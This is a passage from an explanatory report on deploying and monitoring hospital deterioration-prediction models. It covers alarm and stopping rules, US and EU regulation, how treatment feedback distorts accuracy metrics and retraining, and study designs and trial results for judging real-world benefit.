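The ward from earlier sections, with about 150 deteriorations and 405 flags a month, could adopt the following rules. The limits are examples.

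| Rule | Limit | Action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | In the silent run, sensitivity of at least 75%, PPV of at least 25% and no more than 15 flags a day | Launch | Clinical committee |
| Data alarm | Under 95% of expected scores in a day, or an input that stays empty | Return to NEWS2 while engineers repair the feed | On-call engineer |
| Workload alarm | More than 18 flags a day, averaged over a week | Find the cause, then consider a higher threshold | Ward manager |
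| Performance alarm | PPV outside 23% to 37%, or no more than 110 of 150 deteriorations flagged in a month | Find the cause and test updates, simplest first | Model's owner |
| Update | The new version passes the acceptance rule on recent patients, and no patient group's catch rate falls by more than 5 points | Replace the old version, but keep it ready | Clinical committee |
| Stop | PPV below 10% for a month | Switch off the alerts | Named senior doctor |

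The stopping limit is the lowest risk at which a visit is worthwhile, 10% in the earlier example. Pausing the model is enough if the problem is temporary or an update can fix it. If no update passes the acceptance rule, or the model no longer does better than NEWS2, the hospital should retire the model. The limits on PPV and sensitivity need adjusting once staff act on the flags, because a correct flag looks like a false positive when treatment prevents the predicted event.

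Marcus Schabacker, head of the US nonprofit ECRI, urges hospitals to decide before introducing a tool who will be responsible for overriding it immediately, suspending it across a unit and deciding that it is safe to restart (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026). The article suggests drills to test the plan. A drill on this ward could check whether nurses can still calculate NEWS2 promptly at 03:00 after months of relying on the model.

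### What regulators require in late 2026

In the United States, the duties depend on whether a model counts as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some decision-support software, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). This guidance replaced the 2022 version on 6 January 2026, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). Exempt software must meet four criteria. For example, it can't analyse medical images, and it must support a clinician's judgement without replacing or directing it.

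Most sepsis and deterioration alerts probably remain outside the exemption. The new guidance drops most of the language that automatically excluded software for time-critical decisions, but the National Law Review notes that the exclusion remains in at least one place. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* quotes an example that the FDA still regards as a device, software that predicts the risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours. A tool that predicts sepsis within 12 hours is very similar.

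The FDA lets device manufacturers get approval for future updates in advance. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced a final version from December 2024, covers plans that list the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test them and what risks they carry. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the manufacturer can make the changes in an approved plan without a new application for each one. Other changes may still need one. A hospital buying a model should ask which updates the plan covers and how much notice it will get. According to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*, an international forum of regulators has since issued guidance on such plans for software, aiming to align national rules.

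The FDA's approach to monitoring devices in use is less settled. On 18 November 2026, Schabacker announced that ECRI had an FDA contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real hospitals over time. ECRI is recruiting hospitals, but Schabacker gave no timetable. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to monitor generative AI devices after launch. Neither step creates a new duty for hospitals.

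There is also debate about how to regulate models that hospitals build for themselves. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use. He argues against both regulating them as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated.

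In the European Union, the AI Act of 2024 classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an independent assessment before sale. Manufacturers must monitor these systems after launch, but they don't need a new assessment for changes they specified in the original one. Hospitals must follow the manufacturer's instructions, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. If they find a serious risk, they must suspend use and report it. These duties were originally due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to 2 August 2028.

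## Allowing for the model's own effect on care and data

Suppose 50 of a ward's 1,000 patients would deteriorate under usual care. A model flags 100 patients, including 40 of those 50, and clinicians respond with treatment that halves the flagged patients' risk. Now 20 of the flagged patients deteriorate instead of 40, and the ward has 30 deteriorations instead of 50. But the model's measured PPV falls from 40% to 20%, and its measured sensitivity falls from 80% to 67% (20 of 30), although it misses the same ten patients as before.

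Both falls are feedback effects, which are changes in outcomes or records that occur because people act on a model's output. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) notes that when an intervention prevents the predicted event, it also removes the evidence that the prediction was correct.

If staff treat flagged patients regardless of how sick they look,

measured PPV = PPV under usual care × (1 − share of flagged patients treated × reduction in their risk).

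On the ward from earlier sections, PPV is 30%. If nurses visit every flagged patient and prevent a quarter of the deteriorations, PPV falls to 22.5%, just below the control limits of 23% to 37%. The alarm would then go off because the visits work, while a PPV that stayed at 30% might mean that the visits prevent nothing.

### Retraining on the results of treatment

Suppose the hospital treats only patients whose predicted risk is above 30%, and retrains the model each time using only data from the latest period, without recording who was treated. The 100 flagged patients in the example would then have the following outcomes.

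| Period | Predicted risk | Treatment | Deteriorations per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | None | No | 40 |
| Original model | 40% | Yes | 20 |
| After the first retraining | 20% | No | 40 |
| After the second retraining | 40% | Yes | 20 |

After the first retraining, the model predicts low risk for these patients, so staff stop treating them and the deteriorations return. Keeping some older records in the training data would slow the cycle.

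If the amount of treatment rises with predicted risk, the predicted risk may settle at a stable value instead. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a person whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. The predicted risk could settle at 30%, which prompts a milder treatment that leaves the true risk at 30%. The prediction is then accurate, but the person's risk is three times what it would be with full treatment.

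### Gloomy predictions that come true

Feedback can also make a model look better than it is. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) give a hypothetical example in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*. A hospital withholds ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, from patients whose predicted survival is below 10%. Its model, trained on records from 2015 to 2020, predicts 9% survival for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The patient does not receive ECMO and dies, so the prediction appears correct.

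Over the next five years, the hospital refuses ECMO to other patients like this one, and more of them die. The updated model then predicts 0% survival for this group. ECMO may have improved in the meantime, but the hospital has not recently treated any of these patients with it, so its data cannot show an improvement. This kind of feedback may become visible only after a model has been in use for some time, according to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of predictions that alter their own outcomes.

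### How AUROC can rise while patients do worse

The main result of *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) is that a model can keep or even improve its AUROC while its use harms patients. The paper's example is radiotherapy for end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, a hospital uses a model to treat only the patients predicted to live longest, those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The survival figures below are invented, with 100 patients in each group.

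| Tumour | Six-month survival when everyone had radiotherapy | Six-month survival with the model in use |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 70% | 70%, still treated |
| Fast-growing | 50% | 30%, no longer treated |

Twenty more patients die within six months. The AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.70, counting tied scores as half, because the untreated patients now die at an even higher rate than the others.

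The proof covers a deliberately simple setting:

- Treatment, outcome and the patient feature that the model adds each have only two values.
- Before the model, the hospital treated either everyone or no one.
- With the model, it treats only one of the two groups.
- The mix of patients stays the same.

Care therefore changes for only one group, and the direction of the AUROC shows whether that group did better or worse.

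| Whom the hospital treats with the model | Whom it treated before | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | No one | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good prognosis | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good prognosis | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |

The ward example belongs in the first row, and the radiotherapy example in the last. The result does not depend on the model's accuracy on past data, so even an excellent external validation does not protect against harm. In numerical experiments, some harmful policies raised the AUROC by more than 0.1, and harm could occur without large differences in how well treatment worked for the two groups.

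Few hospitals meet these conditions exactly. Most already treat only some patients before deploying a model, and ordinary drift can also change the AUROC. The table is therefore more useful as a warning against judging a model by AUROC alone than as a test for harm.

In the same setting, a model that is perfectly calibrated both before and after launch either has not changed treatment or has changed it only where treatment doesn't affect the outcome being predicted. In the radiotherapy example, the model would still predict 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 30% of them would survive, so a calibration check would detect the change that the AUROC did not reveal.

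A model that helped a hospital stop an ineffective treatment would stay calibrated while sparing patients the side effects. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions. But if an alert is meant to prevent the event it predicts, unchanged calibration is a reason to ask whether anyone is acting on it.

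### Simulated retraining on 130,000 intensive care admissions

*Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (preprint 2022, final version October 2023) gives the most detailed estimate of the damage from retraining. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues used 130,000 intensive care admissions from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York and the MIMIC-IV database in Boston. When a simulated flag prevented a death or a kidney injury, they changed the patient's recorded outcome.

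The study tested three scenarios. The middle column gives the final version's results, as reported in ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time*, and the last column gives examples from the preprint.

| Scenario | Loss | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining a model that predicts death | 9% to 39% of specificity after one retraining | Specificity from 0.44 to 0.27 |
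| Training a new model for death after a kidney injury model has been in use | 8% to 15% of specificity | Specificity from 0.63 to 0.54 |
| Using both models at once | 1% to 28% of effective accuracy | Effective accuracy for death from 0.49 to 0.35 |

The losses are relative percentages, not percentage points. A fall in specificity from 0.44 to 0.27 is 17 percentage points, or 39% of the original value. This is still a large loss, since among 900 survivors it would raise the number of false alarms from 504 to 657.

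In the first two scenarios, the researchers varied the share of correctly predicted outcomes that flags prevented. This share combines how often clinicians act with how well the action works. If they act on half of the correct flags and save one in ten of those patients, it is 5%. For the retrained model, specificity averaged over all rounds was:

| Share of correctly predicted deaths prevented | Average specificity | Relative loss |
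|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | None |
| 5% | 0.48 | 20% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 31% |

Performance fell mostly in the first one or two rounds, then roughly levelled off. At 5%, the first retraining also lowered the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74, and retrained models tended to underestimate risk.

In the second scenario, the new model performed worse because preventing a kidney injury can also prevent a later death. Of the 1,074 deaths in its training data, 404 followed a kidney injury. The earlier model's flags removed 18 of these 404 deaths at the 5% setting and 185 at the 50% setting. Even at 50%, the AUROC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, so a hospital that checked only the AUROC could easily overlook the loss of specificity.

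The third scenario varied only how often clinicians acted on a prediction. It assumed that any resulting change in care made the other model's prediction for that patient invalid. When clinicians acted on 10% of predictions, 118 kidney injury predictions became invalid, compared with 5,841 at 75%. This growth is close to the square of how often clinicians acted, since acting 7.5 times as often gave about 50 times as many invalid predictions, although Vaid and colleagues describe it as exponential. They recommend recalculating all of a patient's predictions after each change in care.

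### The assumptions behind the losses

The lowest setting in the retraining scenario, where 5% of correctly predicted events are prevented, is probably the most realistic. Nurses at Duke ignored 86% of advisories, so preventing 5% there would require the response to work for about one in three of the patients who received it. Preventing 50% would require clinicians to act on every correct flag and save half the patients.

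Yet the 5% setting already produced about two-thirds of the average loss seen at 50%. One likely reason is that the researchers assumed a rate of death from neglect that did not depend on how often clinicians followed the flags. They supposed that staff would pay less attention to patients with low scores, and that 1% of the patients the model had correctly classed as survivors would die as a result.

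The assumption about neglect matters because the researchers reset the threshold after each retraining to catch 90% of deaths. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients die, and the model has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 44%. At the 5% setting, flagging patients prevents four or five of the 90 deaths the model predicted. Neglect adds about four deaths, all among patients below the threshold. The old threshold would then catch only 86% of deaths, compared with 89.5% without neglect, so the hospital would have to lower it and accept many more false alarms.

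Vaid and colleagues say that retraining impairs the model even without neglect. They also evaluated retrained models against the altered outcomes, so a patient saved by a flag can count as a false positive. Some of the measured loss in performance therefore comes from how they measured it, as in the ward example, and not from worse predictions.

The simulation is good evidence that retraining without treatment records can do harm, but a hospital should not expect a 39% loss. The final version recommends simulating the planned updates at each site before launch. A hospital could add prevented events to a replay to do this, using its own estimates of adherence and treatment effect.

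### Recording who had treatment and why

Vaid calls on health systems to start tracking patients whose care a prediction has influenced (*What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, University of Michigan). Each patient's record needs several entries, since *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates four facts: what the model recommended, whether the clinician factored it into the decision, what the clinician decided, and what treatment the patient received.

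A treatment can match the model's recommendation even if the model had no influence on it. Suppose 70 of 100 flagged patients receive antibiotics, but clinicians would have treated 50 of them anyway. The alert changed care for only 20 patients. A mismatch is also ambiguous, because the clinician may have disagreed with the model, or the patient may have refused the drug.

Even a complete record does not make retraining safe. Dropping treated patients from the data, for example, can understate risk. Suppose staff in the ward example treat the 60 sickest-looking of the 100 flagged patients, and 32 of those 60 would have deteriorated without treatment. Eight of the 40 untreated patients deteriorate. Their rate is 20%, half the 40% risk that the whole flagged group would have had without treatment.

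Vaid and colleagues tested dropping these patients and, separately, adding an input that shows whether staff had acted on a prediction. Neither method fully restored specificity. Dropping patients also leaves fewer examples of the outcome, and models tended to rely too heavily on the added input. The main burden of record-keeping is clinicians' time, because software can log that an alert appeared but not whether it changed a decision.

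Models that detect a condition already present are easier to check, because later treatment cannot change whether the patient had it at the time of the scan. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* describes a system that uses a language model to extract diagnoses from radiology reports and compares them with an imaging model's output. Experts review the disagreements because the extracted diagnoses can also be wrong. This method cannot check a prediction of deterioration that treatment then prevented, because no report can show that the patient would have deteriorated.

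### Leaving a random share of patients unflagged

A held-out group is a random share of patients for whom staff see no score. These patients receive usual care, so their outcomes show what the model should predict. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose retraining only on this group. Their example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. If doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, a model retrained on all patients would underestimate the risk for similar women in future.

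The price is that held-out patients lose the benefit of the score. A larger group improves the next version but leaves more people without the current one. If *N* patients pass through between updates and the hospital holds out *n* of them,

expected events = *k*₁*n* + *k*₂(*n*) × (*N* − *n*),

where *k*₁ is the event rate without a score and *k*₂(*n*) is the rate with a score trained on *n* held-out patients. Suppose *N* is 20,000, *k*₁ is 5%, and *k*₂(*n*) is 3% plus 4 ÷ *n*, so that 1,000 training patients give a rate of 3.4%.

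| Patients held out | Expected deteriorations |
|---|---|
| 500 | 766 |
| 1,000 | 696 |
| 2,000 | 676 |
| 4,000 | 696 |
| 10,000 | 804 |

Holding out 2,000 patients is best in this example. About 100 of them would deteriorate, 36 more than if the new score had been used in their care.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, with well-chosen group sizes and update intervals, the method's extra harm compared with a perfectly accurate score grows more slowly than the number of patients. Eight times as many patients bring only about four times the extra harm. If a hospital never updates the score, or retrains it on everyone, the same increase in patients brings at least eight times the extra harm. The proof assumes that risks drift gradually and that harm depends directly on the score's error.

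They therefore argue that holding no one out can be the less ethical choice, since it leaves every future patient with a worse score. The argument is most persuasive when the outcome is mild or usual care already works well. They accept that the method is unsuitable if going without a score is unacceptable for even one patient. The comparison can also fail if doctors learn which patients the model tends to flag and treat similar held-out patients the same way. Assigning whole teams of clinicians to work with or without the score would reduce this problem.

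Measuring PPV takes fewer patients than retraining the model. On the ward with 13 or 14 flags a day and a PPV of 30%, estimating PPV to within 10 percentage points takes 81 patients whose flags stay hidden. Hiding a random 10% of flags would provide that many patients in about 60 days. Around 24 of the 81 would deteriorate. If visits prevent a quarter of deteriorations, showing the flags would have prevented six of those.

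A randomised trial can supply the same information. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) describes a programme to prevent readmissions that treats everyone above a fixed score. This leaves no untreated high-risk patients for comparison, and pausing the programme could leave its staff without work. A trial keeps the staff working while providing an untreated control group.

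Using only the control group gives an unbiased AUROC but discards half the data in an evenly split trial. Averaging the AUROCs of the two groups is biased. If every patient in the ward example were in such a trial, the flag's AUROC would be 0.87 among controls and 0.79 among treated patients, which averages to 0.83. The bias can also favour the wrong model when two models differ in how closely their scores track the benefit of treatment.

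Chen and colleagues correct the treated group's data in two ways and average the results. The first uses the control group to estimate each treated patient's risk without treatment, then counts a patient with a 40% risk as 0.4 of an event and 0.6 of a non-event. The second adjusts the observed outcomes for the estimated treatment effect. In tests on simulated and real data, the method identified the better model more reliably than an analysis of controls alone. It depends on good estimates of risk and benefit, which are hard to obtain from a small trial.

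Hospitals that treat strictly by score may be able to estimate a model's effect without randomisation. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) extends a method that compares patients just above and just below the flagging threshold. To allow for model updates, the extended method also calculates the scores that earlier versions would have given each new patient. Such comparisons are most informative about patients near the threshold and less so about the sickest.

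### Predicting risk without treatment

Another remedy is to include treatment in the model. For the flagged patients in the ward example, the model would give two estimates, a 40% risk without treatment and a 20% risk with it. Staff would use the risk without treatment to decide whom to treat, and successful treatment would no longer make these patients look low-risk when the model is next updated.

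Balcarcel and colleagues recommend this approach, known as prediction under intervention, but note that it ideally needs data from randomised trials. With ordinary records, the developer must assume that the data include every important reason why clinicians treated some patients and not others. The model also needs examples of similar patients who went untreated, and new records will lack these if staff treat everyone it flags.

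According to *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026), blood pressure drugs reduce risk, but ordinary models often associate them with higher risk, probably because people who take them were already at higher risk. Fixing the drugs' effect at its true value, taken from trials, makes the advice about treatment more sensible but can worsen discrimination and calibration. The study therefore proposes two linked models, one that predicts risk at the first visit under the patient's current treatment and another that handles later changes in treatment.

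A simpler idea is to give the model its own earlier prediction as an input. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) tried this, and the results at first seemed to solve the problem. But the model's output depended heavily on how it was then used, and the paper presents the experiment as a warning against deploying such models naively.

### Monitoring that allows for treatment

Hospitals can also leave the model alone and correct the monitoring. One method tracks only untreated patients, whose outcomes the model has not altered. This would mislead for AUROC, because few of them have high scores. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, show that it can work for calibration, which compares patients with similar predictions, if one of two conditions holds:

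- Among patients with the same score and other recorded data, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would happen without treatment.
- Clinicians do pick the sicker patients, but the resulting bias stays constant over time.

In the earlier example, 20% of untreated flagged patients deteriorated, although the risk for the whole flagged group was 40%. If the untreated rate later rises to 30% and the gap between the two figures is still 20 percentage points, the group's risk has risen to 50%. But the untreated rate would also rise if clinicians became worse at picking the sickest patients, and the monitor would show the same rise in either case.

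If clinicians trust the model enough to treat nearly everyone with a high score, the monitor has few untreated high-risk patients and takes longer to detect a problem. Feng and colleagues also applied their method to a model that predicts nausea after surgery. The method raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic for a frozen version of the model, while a continually retrained version stayed calibrated.

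The alternative is to randomise treatment and weight the results. Suppose half of 100 flagged patients have a 60% risk and half have a 20% risk. The hospital gives usual care to a random 10% of the first half and 30% of the second:

| Risk without treatment | Patients with usual care | Deteriorations | Weight | Estimated deteriorations in the whole half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5 of 50 | 3 | 10 | 30 |
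| 20% | 15 of 50 | 3 | 3.3 | 10 |

The weighted total is 40 in 100, the correct PPV under usual care. Without weights, the estimate would be six in 20, or 30%. The drawbacks are that some patients known to be at high risk go untreated and that a few of them strongly influence the result.

*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares six such procedures for a readmission model that prompts follow-up appointments. Each procedure pairs one of three standards with data from either randomised treatment or ordinary care. The first standard is overall PPV and negative predictive value (the share of unflagged patients who stay well), the second is the same two measures in patient subgroups, and the third is whether predicted risks are too extreme in any subgroup.

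Of the standards used by the six procedures, the third detected sudden drops in performance most reliably in simulations. Randomisation made little difference to it, and it does not need untreated examples of every kind of patient. However, it is harder to interpret than PPV, and an alarm may reflect poor calibration that was present from the start. Randomisation helped the other two standards only when the change affected the treatment that clinicians seldom chose. Without randomisation, these two also need a period after launch in which the hospital only learns how clinicians assign treatment.

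A monitor that ignored treatment was the fastest to detect the change when it affected all patients, partly because PPV had already dropped at launch, but was among the slowest in some other cases.

Feng and colleagues consider the third standard with ordinary records a reasonable choice for the readmission model. It avoids withholding treatment, but it assumes that the records contain every important reason for a clinician's decision, which a hospital cannot confirm from the records alone. A nurse's unrecorded impression that a patient looks unwell would be enough to violate the assumption. The hospital could periodically check the monitor against a small held-out group, but those patients would go without flags.

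## Checking simulated value against results in live use

Measuring the operational value of alerts requires a comparison with similar patients who go without them. Suppose the ward from earlier sections switches on its alerts and deteriorations fall from 50 to 42 per 1,000 patients, close to the 40 that a workflow simulation had forecast. The alerts may not explain the fall, because the ward may also have hired two nurses that month or admitted healthier patients.

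Routine monitoring, such as a monthly chart of deaths, may show that an early benefit has faded, but it can't show whether the model caused the change because there is no comparison group, as Fosset and colleagues point out. Positive predictive value and calibration can't show this either, because both can look worse when treatment prevents the outcomes the model predicted.

### Matching the evidence to the use

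The evidence a hospital needs depends on how a model's score leads to action. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

| Use of the output | Example | Main question | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | Deterioration scores that clinicians don't see | Is the model accurate enough here, with a tolerable number of alerts? | Discrimination, calibration, PPV, expected alerts, results by patient group |
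| A person reviews it before acting | An alert that a clinician checks before ordering tests | Does the workflow change care and improve outcomes compared with usual care? | Alerts acknowledged, time to action, treatment given, workload, outcomes |
| A person reviews it afterwards | Software starts outreach, and staff check some cases later | Do the right cases reach a person while there is time to correct errors? | Cases escalated, errors found, time to correction, outcomes |
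| Automated | Software carries out a low-risk action under set rules | Is the workflow still safe and effective, and are its errors tolerable? | Effects of false positives and false negatives, safety events, remaining human work |

Only a silent run needs no comparison group, because it isn't used to claim a benefit. Poursoltan and colleagues expect review before action to remain the right choice for many tools, and they don't treat the four options as stages to move through in order.

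Some measurements from live use are easy to misread. When clinicians nearly always follow a model, they may be relying on it sensibly or too much. When software acts on its own and staff later check only a sample of its actions, they can miss most of the errors. For example, if the software sends 200 messages a week, ten of them to the wrong patients, and staff check a random 20, they will find one of the ten on average.

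### Designs for a live comparison

| Design | Comparison | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise patients or alerts | Flagged patients whose alerts staff can see, and flagged patients whose alerts stay hidden | The same staff treat both groups |
| Randomise wards | Wards with and without the model | Few independent units, and patients move between them |
| Staggered roll-out | Hospitals already using the model and hospitals still waiting | Care may improve over the same period for other reasons |
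| Interrupted time series | The trend before launch and the trend after | Something else may have changed at launch |
| Threshold comparison | Patients just above and just below the flagging threshold | The result may not apply to patients far from the threshold |

Randomising alerts needs the fewest patients. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level,

patients per group = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

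where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the event rates in the two groups. If visits reduce the flagged patients' risk by a quarter, from 29.6% to 22.2%, the trial needs about 545 patients per group. The ward would flag that many in 81 days.

However, hiding alerts also changes the workload. The ward has 13 or 14 flags a day and a nurse with time for eight visits. With half the alerts hidden, the nurse can reach every patient whose alert is visible. After a full launch, the nurse could reach only eight of the flagged patients. If the nurse chose those eight at random, the trial would overstate the benefit per flag by about 70%. Nurses may also look harder at patients who resemble those with alerts, which would make the trial understate the benefit.

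Randomising whole wards avoids most of this, but patients on a ward share staff and routines, so their outcomes tend to be alike. The number of patients must grow by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC,

where *m* is the number of patients per ward and the ICC, or intraclass correlation, measures how alike they are. With 135 flagged patients per ward and an ICC of 0.02, the factor is 3.7, and the trial needs 30 wards where eight would otherwise have been enough. A trial on a handful of wards therefore can't separate the model's effect from ordinary differences between wards. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a non-randomised comparison with this limitation. It covered 2,740 patients on only four units, and the software generated alerts for both groups but sent them for only one.

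A staggered roll-out suits a health system that wants every hospital to have the model eventually. Each hospital serves as a comparison until it starts using the model. If the order is random, the design is called a stepped-wedge trial. Data collected with the model come mostly from later months than data collected without it, so the analysis has to adjust for trends over time.

Those trends can easily make a model look beneficial when it isn't. If a hospital's death rate has been falling by 0.05 percentage points a month for years, the average rate would be 0.6 points lower in the 12 months after launch than in the 12 months before, even if the model had no effect. An interrupted time series analysis extends the old trend past the launch date and tests whether the death rate departs from it.

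Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, studied a UK hospital before and after it began sending abnormal vital signs to its rapid response team. Deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients (8.1%) to 147 among 2,263 (6.5%). Because the study compared only two periods, it can't show whether deaths were already falling.

A threshold comparison, or regression discontinuity design, compares patients just below the alert threshold with those just above it, because patients with nearly the same score have nearly the same risk. Suppose 18% of patients with a score of 57 deteriorate, 19% at 58 and 20% at 59. Alerts begin at 60, where the trend suggests 21% would deteriorate without them. If only 17% do, the estimated effect is a reduction of four percentage points. The estimate is invalid if something else also starts at 60,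 such as a closer observation policy. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* used this design on four general medicine units at one hospital from January 2021 to November 2022. The alerts came from the Epic Deterioration Index, a score built into Epic's health record, and prompted a joint response by nurses and doctors.

### Remote nurses at Kaiser Permanente

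The best-known positive result comes from Kaiser Permanente, which introduced a deterioration model at 19 hospitals in northern California in a staggered roll-out between 2016 and 2019. Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020) describe the roll-out in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration*. Nurses working remotely reviewed the records of patients with high scores and contacted the rapid response team at the patient's hospital.

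The study compared patients who reached the alert threshold after their hospital launched the programme with patients who reached it at hospitals where nobody yet received alerts. This is fairer than comparing patients who had alerts with patients who didn't, because everyone in both groups had a high score. The risk of death within 30 days was 16% lower with the programme (adjusted relative risk 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90).

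An alert can fail because the score picks the wrong patients, staff don't see the alert, they don't act on it, or the action doesn't help. Kaiser paid remote nurses to read the alerts so that they wouldn't go unseen. At Duke, ward nurses received the advisories on top of their other work and ignored most of them. Kaiser's result therefore reflects the combined effect of the model and the remote nurses. A hospital that buys a similar model without hiring the nurses shouldn't expect the same benefit, and a forecast of operational value should include the nurses' salaries.

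### Automatic pages at RWJBarnabas Health

Nahass, Hanna and colleagues published a larger test of the Epic index in *NEJM AI* in 2026. It covered 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 New Jersey hospitals, according to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*. The index updates every 15 minutes, and the software automatically pages the rapid response team when a score is in the top band. It sends no page if the patient is already in intensive care or receiving comfort care, or has had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours, as Pennic (2026) explains in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*.

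After the launch, the death rate among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. The unadjusted odds of death fell by 24% and the risk-adjusted odds by 18%, so part of the unadjusted improvement came from differences between the patients before and after the launch. Rapid response activations rose from 25.3% to 37.5% of high-risk stays, and transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

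The rise in activations is good evidence that staff saw the alerts and acted on them. Whether the extra visits explain the fall in deaths is less clear. An 18% reduction in odds, from a starting risk of 23.1%, is about 3.3 fewer deaths per 100 stays. The team attended 12.2 more patients per 100. If the extra visits alone had prevented these deaths, they would have saved 27% of the patients visited, but only 23% of high-risk patients died before the programme. Either the extra patients were much sicker than average, or something else helped. For example, the team may have got to some patients sooner that it would have attended anyway. The researchers credit a combination of staff education, greater awareness and alerts.

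Other changes could also have contributed. Becker's Hospital Review reported that the programme began in February 2023, while the health system was finishing its move to Epic's health record. Pennic writes that the steady rate of intensive care transfers proves early visits prevent escalation, but a before-and-after comparison can't prove that.

The index may not be the most valuable part. When Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) compared six early warning scores on records from seven Yale New Haven hospitals, the free NEWS score outperformed the index. The same automatic pages might work as well or better with NEWS, and a trial that randomised wards to one score or the other could test this.

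### Whether more escalation is good or bad

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, the study of patients near the threshold, also reported a benefit from the Epic index. Among 9,938 patients, it found that the intervention reduced the combined rate of rapid response calls, intensive care transfers and cardiac arrests by 10.4 percentage points. This measure treats a rapid response call as a bad outcome, whereas at RWJBarnabas a 12.2-point rise in these calls was counted as a sign of success.

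Either a fall or a rise in emergency team calls can be a good result, depending on whom the alert summons. In the threshold study, the alert brought the ward's own nurses and doctors to the patient, who might then not need the emergency team. At RWJBarnabas, the alert called that team directly. But fewer calls could also mean that ward staff kept patients who needed more help, and more calls could mean wasted visits. A hospital should therefore decide before launch which direction it expects each measure to move, and why.

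The CONCERN trial, a cluster-randomised trial published in 2025, tested a system that estimates risk from how often and how fully nurses document a patient's condition, on the theory that worried nurses write more. The trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, listed unexpected transfers to intensive care among the negative outcomes it aimed to reduce. These transfers rose by 25%, which the researchers then explained as a sign of earlier rescue. That explanation fits the fall in deaths, but it would be more convincing if the protocol had predicted the rise.

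### The CONCERN trial

Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) randomised 74 hospital units in two US health systems and reported the results in the preprint *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*. In half of the units, nurses and doctors saw a green, yellow or red icon beside each patient's name. Escalation policies stayed the same in all units. The analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays. The journal version has since been corrected, so the preprint's figures may not be final.

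| First event during the stay | With CONCERN (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 | 265 | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.78) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 0.93 (0.86 to 0.99) |
| Unexpected transfer to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 1.25 (1.09 to 1.43) |

NEJM Journal Watch puts the death rates at 0.55% and 0.95%, or one death avoided for every 250 patients.

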